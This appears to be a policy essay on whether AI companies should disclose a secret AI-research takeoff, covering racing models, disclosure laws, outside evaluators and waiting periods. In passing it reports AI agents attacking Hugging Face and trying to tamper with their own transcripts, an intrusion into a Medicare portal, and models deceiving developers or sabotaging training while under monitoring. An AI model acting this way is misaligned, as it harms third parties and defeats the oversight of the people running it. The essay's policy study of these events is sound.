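Patel wants to make public release a condition of using a model for further AI research. He argues that leading companies will otherwise have less and less reason to release their best models, partly because releasing them will become more of a burden. Before a launch, a company has to build filters for dangerous requests, design the product, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies and do legal work. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but AI research doesn't need, such as designing slides. During a takeoff, the people and chips used for this could be doing much faster research instead. Releases may also become unpopular if each new model threatens the jobs of another group of workers, and a company might avoid a political fight by not launching.

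The second half of the argument is that releasing models will earn less by comparison. Patel thinks a company would make far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of what it has now. Stix and colleagues make a similar point about a "winner takes all" market. They give the extreme example of Safe Superintelligence, which says it plans to make superintelligence its only product. If it follows that plan, it will never release the models it builds along the way.

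Patel may overstate the rise in costs. AI that can do most of a company's research could presumably also write filters and prepare a launch, so a release would take less staff time. It would be harder to reduce the need for chips, because a chip can't serve customers and run research at the same time. His argument also assumes that a company has enough money to wait. One that depends on next quarter's sales may have to release a model even if it would prefer to withhold it.

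Developers may have commercial reasons to hold models back even without a takeoff. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company with a long lead should sell access to its model at a high price, while a company with a narrow lead may do better to keep the model to itself and sell products that its competitors can't yet build. The article counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies with narrow leads. But it concedes that they would lose most of their revenue from selling direct access, and it quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejecting the idea: "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

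A company may also hold a model back for a reason it doesn't give. Big Technology asked whether Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were marketing or an excuse for lacking the computing power to serve the public.

A company that stops releasing its best models can still tell outsiders how fast it is progressing, as Anthropic did by giving METR access.

### Governments, outside experts and common limits

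The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about capabilities could make nationalisation more likely, because a government could see exactly when and where it needed to step in. Publishing source code could have the opposite effect, since a government can't easily take over a technology that groups in many countries already have. A company that feared nationalisation would therefore have most reason to hide its progress.

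Governments can also intervene more mildly. According to Tech Trenches' *Amodei and Altman Got the AI Gate They Wanted*, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to only about 20 organisations, each individually approved by the US government. The executive order behind the arrangement was voluntary by its own terms. Altman said such arrangements shouldn't become the norm. A company that wants to choose its own customers could decide to say less about its next model.

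But governments can also reward openness. Stix and colleagues suggest that a company could tell officials about its internal models in exchange for access to energy and better protection against spies. Both would be valuable during a takeoff.

Outside experts can help a company too. Bostrom points out that developers can fool themselves more easily about an AI system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on what it can do. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' optimism. METR's work at Anthropic supports this, since it concluded that the company's public risk report had understated its acceleration. Bostrom also says that openness helps companies recruit, because researchers like to publish and build reputations. That motive will weaken if AI takes over more of the research and companies hire fewer people.

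The last motive for disclosure is to slow down without falling behind. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures in November, Altman wrote in a post that he hoped the field could agree on "common limits" (reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control*, 2026). A company can keep to a shared limit with confidence only if it can tell whether the others are keeping to it. The only company to publish its pace would take a risk, because its rivals could use the figures to judge how hard they had to race.

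### An illustrative decision

A simple calculation shows how the chance of discovery affects a company's choice. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that announcing a takeoff would cost the company *R*, through regulation and faster rivals. Concealing it costs nothing unless somebody finds out before the work is finished, in which case the company loses *D*. *D* is larger than *R* because the company also loses people's trust. If the chance of discovery is *q*, concealment costs *qD* on average, so it pays when

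q < R / D

With *R* = 20 and *D* = 50, the threshold is 0.4, so the company should conceal the takeoff if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 40%.

The chance of discovery grows with time. At a discovery rate of 0.1 a month, it is 1 − exp(−0.1*t*) over *t* months, which gives 0.26 over three months and 0.70 over twelve. The company loses 13 on average if it keeps the secret for three months and 35 if it keeps it for twelve, compared with 20 if it announces. Secrecy and announcement lead to the same average loss when the secret lasts just over five months.

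The company therefore has an incentive to hurry. Suppose a careful project would take eight months. The chance of discovery would be 0.55 and the average cost of secrecy about 28, so the company would do better to announce. If it skipped some safety tests and finished in four months, secrecy would cost about 16.5, which is 3.5 less than announcing, not counting any harm the skipped tests would have prevented.

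The company also has less reason to disclose a secret project as the work goes on, even though its systems become more capable and outsiders have a greater need to know. Three months into a five-month project, the chance of discovery in the remaining two months is only 0.18. The expected loss from staying quiet is therefore 9, while the loss from disclosing is still at least 20.

The company's calculation leaves out harm to other people. Suppose a three-month secret causes everyone else a loss of 30, because governments and workers lose time to prepare, while an announcement causes them a loss of 10 through market turmoil and fiercer racing. The total loss is 43 with secrecy and 30 with an announcement, but the company stays silent because its own loss is 13 with secrecy and 20 with an announcement. If the announcement caused others a loss of more than 23, silence would be better overall,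 so counting everyone's losses doesn't always favour disclosure. However, part of the company's 20 may not be a loss to society, since a rival that catches up benefits when the company loses its lead.

If better monitoring doubled the discovery rate, the break-even time would fall to about two and a half months. Many companies would then announce, but one that could almost meet the new deadline would have more reason to rush. Telling only a government, in confidence, might cut *R* from 20 to 10 by keeping the news from rivals. The break-even time would then be a little over two months, and rushing would save the company at most 10 instead of 20.

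All this assumes the company knows the discovery rate. If it believed the rate was 0.05 when it was really 0.1, it would think a ten-month secret worthwhile, but the true average cost would be about 32.

### When knowing a rival's strength raises the risk

An announcement also changes how rivals behave, which the example above counts only as part of a single downside. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race between teams and finds that they can become more dangerous when they know more about one another.

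In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team's utility is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners on safety. Each team chooses the safety level that maximizes its expected utility, given what the others are doing.

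Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three levels of information. In the table, *x* is a team's own capability and Δ is the gap between the best team and the second best. Safety can't go above 1, and the disaster formulas hold when µ is small enough that no team reaches that limit.

| What teams know | Safety level | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en) |
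| Only their own capability | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e (for the leader) | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) |

The first formula comes from balancing a gain against a loss. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and then lowering safety only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*).

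When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader can base its safety level, *s*, on its capability lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by at least Δ, so winning would be worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team has no reason to try if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level. With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. With a lead of 0.1, its safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

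For two teams, the full equations give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The risk is always lowest when neither team knows either team's capabilities, but a company that tests its own models every day can hardly avoid knowing its own. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns, private and public knowledge. Public knowledge raises the risk when skill matters a lot, and lowers it when skill matters less and the teams are not bitter enemies. If capabilities are private, a disaster is likely only when the winner is weak, which means that both teams are weak. If they are public, a disaster is likely whenever the two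 teams are close. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. That could reverse the result. At µ = 2, two bitter enemies who don't know each other's strength face a 33% chance of disaster. If openness halved their enmity, the chance would fall to 23%, even though each knew the other's strength.

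### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states, the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

exp(m × kᵢ) / (exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ))

where *k* is capability minus safety and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

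Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public information becomes the riskier of the two when decisiveness (*m*) reaches 6. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part in who wins, so cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning even against a close rival, and knowing that the race is close is less dangerous.

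Emery-Xu and colleagues think states will see a race as decisive when they expect fast progress and know fairly well how to achieve it. A takeoff in which each round of automated research brings steady gains would meet both conditions. Before onset, when nobody knows which methods will work, the race is probably less decisive. If so, companies could share figures about their pace fairly safely in the early stage, but sharing them would become more dangerous later. However, if companies had used the early stage to reach an agreement, they might no longer be in the kind of race that Emery-Xu and colleagues model.

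Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He wanted the United States to think it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did believe the Soviets had a large lead, but the United States responded by building faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. Proof of the real gap might have slowed the missile race. An AI company's unproven claim of a takeoff could likewise lead rivals to speed up, even if it were false.

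Proof can also start a race. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he then sped it up, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without prompting its rivals to do the same. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and there are other explanations, such as that few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known about its weapons.

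In both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser can cause one too. Each side then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both take less care. If neither side knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, both choose about 55% of the safety they would choose if only the winner's counted. This version is closer to AI development, where companies run dangerous models long before anyone wins. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and they could have done so whatever OpenAI's position in the race.

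### Which kinds of openness make races worse

In the race models, information means knowledge of how strong each side is. In practice, a company that talks about its progress may also help its rivals catch up. Bostrom therefore separates openness about code and science from openness about capabilities, safety methods and goals.

Bostrom is most worried about developers sharing code and science. If every developer has the same algorithms, leads shrink and more groups are close to the front, so the leader can't pause without risking being overtaken. He imagines an AI system that works but needs another six months of safety engineering. A team with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but a team with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one.

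By contrast, he thinks openness about safety methods is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally favors openness about goals. Rivals who believe they would share in the benefits of the winner's AI have less reason to cut corners on safety.

Announcing a takeoff would mainly disclose capabilities, and Bostrom sees both advantages and disadvantages in that kind of openness. An announcement would help governments and the public prepare, but it might also intensify the AI race. Bostrom wrote when leading companies still published much of their research. They now keep their best methods secret, so much of the argument about disclosure concerns openness about capabilities, the kind he is least certain about.

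He also points out that openness is a weak promise if a company can withdraw it. A company could publish figures on its pace of progress for years, win trust, and then stop when a takeoff began. The earlier figures would still have been useful, but publishing them wouldn't oblige the company to continue.

### Does fear of panic justify secrecy?

A company might claim that it was hiding a takeoff for the public's own good. To justify that, it would need five premises:

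1. The news would cause serious harm, for example through panic, a bank run or a foreign attack.
2. Secrecy would prevent the harm instead of postponing it.
3. The harm it prevented would be greater than the harm of leaving people uninformed.
4. No milder measure, such as warning banks first, would work as well.
5. The company has the right to decide.

The first premise is weak if it means mass panic, which researchers have seldom found even in real disasters. It is stronger if it means bank runs or attacks by rival states. But foreign intelligence services are among the outsiders most likely to discover a takeoff on their own, so hiding it from the public would do little to prevent an attack.

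The second premise is doubtful because the effects of a successful takeoff would eventually become obvious. Secrecy could make the shock worse, since people would learn about more powerful AI systems with less time to respond, and would learn at the same time that the company had deceived them.

The third premise leaves out consent. People who don't know about a risk can't object to it, vote on it or prepare for it. An elected government could decide for them, as a defender of secrecy might argue it does with other new technologies, but only if it knows about the takeoff. People could also agree in advance to a rule that allowed short delays for a stated purpose, much as they accept that officials plan bank rescues in private, but they couldn't reasonably agree to let a company hide whatever it thought might upset them.

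The fifth premise raises a problem of accountability, because a company that fears panic usually also has a commercial reason to keep quiet, and outsiders can't judge its reasons if they don't know there is a secret. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could gain great power from an undetected intelligence explosion and disrupt democratic institutions. If the company had kept the explosion secret because it thought the public would panic, that decision would also have let it avoid public control.

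Bostrom describes a related dispute between technocrats and supporters of direct democracy. Technocrats might prefer to tell only selected experts and officials, and they could cite the European debate over genetically modified crops, where they think public involvement delayed a useful technology. Supporters of direct democracy reply that AI programmers, executives and officials have their own interests, and that the issue is too important to leave to them. Bostrom doesn't say who is right. But the crop debate is a poor argument for using secrecy to prevent panic, because Europeans who opposed the crops did so through votes, protests and shopping choices, which are ordinary politics. A company that calls such opposition "panic" is in effect arguing that the public might make the wrong decision.

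People could also continue to distrust a company after learning that it had hidden a takeoff. The company might later need them to believe that its systems were under control, or to follow its advice in an emergency. They would have good reason to doubt it, and they might also doubt companies and officials who had been honest.

The argument for secrecy is stronger when a developer withholds a specific fact for a short time. Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in software that many banks use. Publishing the flaw at once would help thieves. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish later, often after 90 days, so someone outside knows about the problem and the secrecy ends. Anthropic's handling of Mythos was similar in that outsiders knew about the danger. The company announced it while giving selected partners early access, and the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve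 reportedly warned major banks about the risks. Those warnings didn't require Anthropic to hide the model's existence.

Fear of a bank run could therefore justify telling regulators a few days before the public, and withholding the details of an attack for longer. It does not justify concealing for months that AI research has sped up, because thieves can't exploit that fact and knowing it would give everyone else a reason to prepare.

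## Rules and proposals on what to disclose and when

A disclosure rule has to settle which facts a company must reveal, who hears them and how soon. Public disclosure reaches everyone, including rivals and foreign spies. Restricted disclosure goes only to a government, an auditor or an evaluator, who may be able to act on facts that would do harm in a newspaper. In a possible takeoff, the facts fall into four groups:

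| Kind of fact | How it helps outsiders prepare | How it helps rivals catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the best internal model can do | Software makers can fix flaws it might find, and officials can plan for misuse | It shows that a goal is reachable, but not how |
| Pace: how fast models are improving | Governments can judge how long they have to act | It shows how hard they would have to race |
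| Method: how the company made its gains | Very little, except for experts who are checking a claim | A great deal |
| Incidents: what went wrong | Other companies can look for the same weakness | Very little |

The case for secrecy is clearest for methods, while incidents are the clearest candidates for publication once the victim has fixed the weakness. The pace of progress matters most for noticing a takeoff, but it is harder to decide what to disclose about it. A company can say that its models are improving twice as fast without saying why, but the evidence for that claim may reveal the method. For example, if the company showed that its speed-up came from cheaper training rather than better data, its rivals would know where to focus their research.

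### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

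A company has to publish a report when it releases a new model, but not when it only uses the model internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

Suppose an unreleased model doubled the pace of a company's research. The act wouldn't require the company to report the doubling. If the company had treated it as a source of catastrophic risk, officials might read about it in a quarterly summary, but the summary wouldn't have to include a figure for the speedup.

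The rules on incidents are also narrow. A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal injured nobody and doesn't seem to have involved deceiving the company, so it probably fell outside both categories. The attack on Hugging Face is less clear because, as Chan and colleagues mention, the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

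New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in early 2026 to follow California's act closely, so it has much the same weakness on internal use. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a stricter deadline than California's.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code asks them to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report before they put the model on the market. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days, for major disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days.

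The EU's AI Act could give officials early notice that a model exists. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. But the act mostly concerns models on the European market and exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. According to one of its explanatory recitals, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules, but another passage excludes some models that a company uses only for internal processes. A company that never sold its best model could argue that it had no obligations to the Commission.

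*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds three gaps in how American and European rules of 2025 treat models that companies use internally. The scope of the rules is ambiguous, so an internal system may escape them. Companies show compliance at particular moments, although internal systems change continuously. Regulators also depend on the companies for information, so they may not know what to ask about. During a takeoff these gaps would reinforce one another, since a model could change several times between reports and the regulator would have no independent reason to ask for an extra one.

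Chan and colleagues similarly find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for AI research inside companies or don't say which figures a company must report. Companies may also treat a legally required report as a formality. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it takes more seriously. He doubts that a legislator could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game.

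### What a useful report would contain

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to give standard figures to officials and outside auditors. The figures would cover AI's share of the research, the pace of progress, how research spending is divided, and how much computing power, data, long training runs and hard-to-automate tasks slow research. To judge whether people still control the work, officials would also need to know how a company decides to give an internal model a wider role, which important research decisions the model influences, who oversees it and what has gone wrong.

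This is restricted disclosure, and it would suit most of these facts. A regulator could learn that experiments no longer slow down a company's research without the company's rivals finding out. The public would still depend on the regulator to act, so a law could also require the company to publish some broad information, such as whether its pace of research had doubled since the last report.

Reporting dates should also depend on the pace of AI progress. If a company had to report each time it made as much progress as it normally makes in three months, it would report about every six weeks at double the normal pace and about every nine days at ten times the normal pace. Nobody could prepare a long risk assessment every nine days, but an automated table of figures might be feasible.

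Chan and colleagues would place the strongest duties on companies whose models lead in AI research ability or exceed some threshold for it. They do not specify the threshold, which would be hard to set because a company could stay below a limit on training operations while its software became much more efficient. They also warn that a government could abuse its powers, for example by slowing research at every company except a favoured one. Requiring the same figures to go to several independent bodies would make such abuse easier to notice.

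Proposals for relations between states include sharing information about incidents and agreeing on norms for reporting early signs of an intelligence explosion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes American steps to set up an incident hotline with China. If an escaped agent damaged a foreign network, a hotline could make the victim less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. It would do less to reassure a rival that suspected a secret takeoff, since the rival would want evidence as well as a phone call.

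In Congress, the Frontier Act would create some ways to check companies' reports. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the bill, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require audits of AI developers, depending on their revenue and resources, and let a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to carry them out. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials would find it hard to show such a risk at a company that had only doubled its pace, so they would need milder powers for the early stage, such as demanding more frequent reports.

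Legislators also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei opposes this for most safety rules, and thezvi agrees. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without requiring at least as much disclosure, outsiders would learn less than they do now.

### Embedded evaluators and the right to publish

Evaluators embedded in a company could see what its written reports leave out. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

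Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact specific passages of their work, but they can challenge the redactions in public. Those in the highest tier, which includes METR, have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

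CNA says that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The terms eventually negotiated gave Anthropic no right to veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace, published on 5 November, was formally separate from this arrangement and began earlier, but it is the best test so far of how much an evaluator with deep access can tell the public. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic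 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

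Brinsa complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. METR came close to agreeing, writing that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". That reliance matters because the judgment was difficult. METR's own staff disagreed about the evidence, so other experts might have read it differently.

The dispute is hard to settle partly because the same information can be useful to both outsiders and rivals. METR's finding that no serious bottleneck was in sight is among the most important things an outsider could learn about a possible takeoff, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, which thezvi regrets. Rivals would also have wanted that analysis, because they could use an account of how one company avoided a bottleneck to avoid it themselves. McCandlish's argument is strong for details of this kind but weaker for bare figures about the pace,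 from which a rival could learn how fast Anthropic is going but not how to keep up.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, had made the general case for publishing evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). Cotra says people talk too readily about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. An accountant can check a company's books against settled standards, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra argues that the field can't develop such standards while it relies on opaque judgment.

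Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on whether AI agents inside the companies might act without authorisation. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This may be because evidence of misbehaviour is mostly embarrassing and less commercially valuable than evidence about the pace of AI progress.

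A company could protect its methods and still let someone check the report's conclusions. It could give the full report to a government body or a second evaluator, who would say publicly whether the evidence supported the conclusions. It could also publish the redacted parts later, when rivals had less to gain from them. The conclusions and the figures on the pace of AI progress would have to be published immediately, because a six-month delay would leave the warning out of date.

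Another weakness is that companies choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic could also decline individual requests during the METR assessment. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept in practice, even at companies that mean well, because they still have intellectual property to hide.

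METR has nevertheless contradicted its hosts in public. In May, it said that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger of automated research. METR also expressed doubts in November about the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If passing a threshold creates a duty to disclose or slow down, the company shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has passed.

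A law could make evaluators more independent. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring evaluators at some companies. They point to the federal office that supervises national banks and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work at American nuclear plants and can't be replaced by a plant's owner for writing an unwelcome report.

### How long a new model should wait

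Evaluators and reports tell outsiders what a company is doing, while a waiting period gives people more time to respond. On 30 November, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop a more capable one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

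Some arithmetic shows what such a wait can do. Suppose each new model needs a certain number of days of research and training before its successor is ready, and no progress happens during the wait. The table gives the resulting pace as a share of the pace without a wait:

| Days to build each successor | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 | 68% | 33% | 25% |
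| 10 | 42% | 14% | 10% |

A wait slows a fast company more than a slow one, as a speed limit should. Even if research took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. The table exaggerates the slowdown because the previous model and the human staff can keep working during the wait. It also doesn't show how much better each generation is. Ord showed that a minimum time per generation rules out infinite growth in finite time, but a very fast takeoff would still be possible.

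If a rule applied only to new models, a company that improves the same model a little every week could say that it never trains a new one. The rule would also need to cover large updates, perhaps by requiring a new waiting period whenever a model's scores rose by a set amount.

A waiting period would help outsiders only if the company had to report the model's existence and abilities when the wait began. A 14-day wait would give officials little time to read the report, ask questions and decide what to do. After finding the Medicare breach, OpenAI took 30 days just to tell the Australian government about it.

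Patel therefore proposes an amendment that would require every company in the industry to make a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. A company could still take time before the release to make the model honest and to build filters against its use for weapons and hacking. It could also make the public version refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to speed up their own. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for internal research only if Fable, its more restricted counterpart, had also been available to the public.

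Under this rule, outsiders would see roughly what a model could do three months before it began to help build the next one. Patel thinks this would alert the public and governments, help developers learn from real use, and stop one company from pulling far ahead in secret. But the rule would also let the model refuse to do AI research, which would hide the ability that matters most for a takeoff. Customers could judge the model's mathematics and coding but would have to guess how much it sped up research. Independent testers would need access to a version that doesn't refuse.

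In the essay where he estimated Anthropic's release gap, Brinton proposes a simpler rule, that companies should use only models they have released. This would close the gap but would not give outsiders Patel's 90 days of warning. It would also need an exception for testing, because a company has to run a model to find out whether it is safe to release. A company could use that exception to hide a great deal of research by calling it "testing".

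| Rule | What outsiders would learn | How someone could find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Nothing, unless the company reports the model | An evaluator checks which models did research, and when |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | The same, though his plan includes evaluators and risk assessments | Evaluators or inspectors check the same records |
| Patel's 90 days of public use | Most of a model's abilities, three months before it helps build a successor | Anyone can check the release date, but only insiders can check internal use |
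| Brinton's released models only | A model's abilities by the time staff rely on it | An employee or evaluator sees an unreleased model at work |

In every case, someone with inside access has to confirm that the company is following the rule. Computer logs would show whether thousands of agents had used a forbidden model for research. An evaluator could also compare digital fingerprints of model files to confirm that the public and internal models shared a core. It would be harder to find small breaches, such as a researcher asking an unreleased model for advice on the next training run.

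A legal waiting period before a model can be used would help employees hold their company to account. Using a model before the period ended would be a violation, so an engineer could report the model's name and a date instead of a general worry about pace. The engineer would also have more legal protection.

### Objections to waiting and releasing

People who oppose release rules worry most about misuse. Some argue that the best internal models are already too dangerous to release, because a determined user may get them to help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company that can't control a model well enough to sell it shouldn't trust it to build a more powerful one. He thinks the problems a company must solve before releasing a model publicly are a subset of those it must solve before using it for recursive self-improvement.

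That is persuasive if the danger comes from the model. A monitor that can't catch a model scheming while it works for a customer probably won't catch it sabotaging the next training run. But if the danger comes from the user, a model can be safe to use internally and still unsafe to release. A perfectly obedient model would be safe with a small group of trusted researchers and dangerous with a terrorist, so it would be reasonable to keep it from the public. Under Patel's rule, the company would then have to build filters that terrorists couldn't defeat or leave the model out of its research. The rule could allow release to approved testers instead of the public in such cases, but companies would then have a reason to describe every model as too dangerous.

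Patel's rule could also encourage companies to rush releases. The 90 days begin at release, so a company that wanted to use its model for research would gain by releasing it before finishing the filters. Amodei's waiting period avoids this incentive because it doesn't depend on a release.

Public release and a waiting period both carry a risk of theft. A public release lets rivals train cheaper models on the new model's answers, and companies often run their products on other firms' servers, which gives thieves more places to attack. With a 90-day waiting period, a foreign state that stole the model on the first day could use it for research three months before its owner could. The wait is much safer if the company improves its security first.

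A slower pace also postpones medical discoveries and other benefits, and no one can say in advance how many. But a delay of a few weeks may be useful if staff use the time to work on safety. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show how many of the issues were serious.

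An American law wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, which could catch up while American companies waited. Amodei opposes a full pause partly for this reason. On milder measures, thezvi summarises him as saying that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, such as by restricting chip exports. How long the United States could wait and still stay ahead depends on the size of its lead, which would shrink if spies stole models during the wait. An agreement with China would be better, but it would require checks that each side trusted.

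Others object that these rules do too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that AI safety experts thought Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar called again for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". A waiting period does delay advances without preventing them, so its supporters would have to show that people could use the extra time to decide whether to go on. Amodei's plan partly addresses this by also requiring companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and to meet safety standards before advancing further. Current state laws have no comparable requirements.

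### Publishing a number to agree on a limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the November post that contained OpenAI's perplexity figures, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on a measurement instead of a date. He admitted that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

The figures are logarithms of perplexity, the measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. If they are natural logarithms, they convert as follows:

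| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
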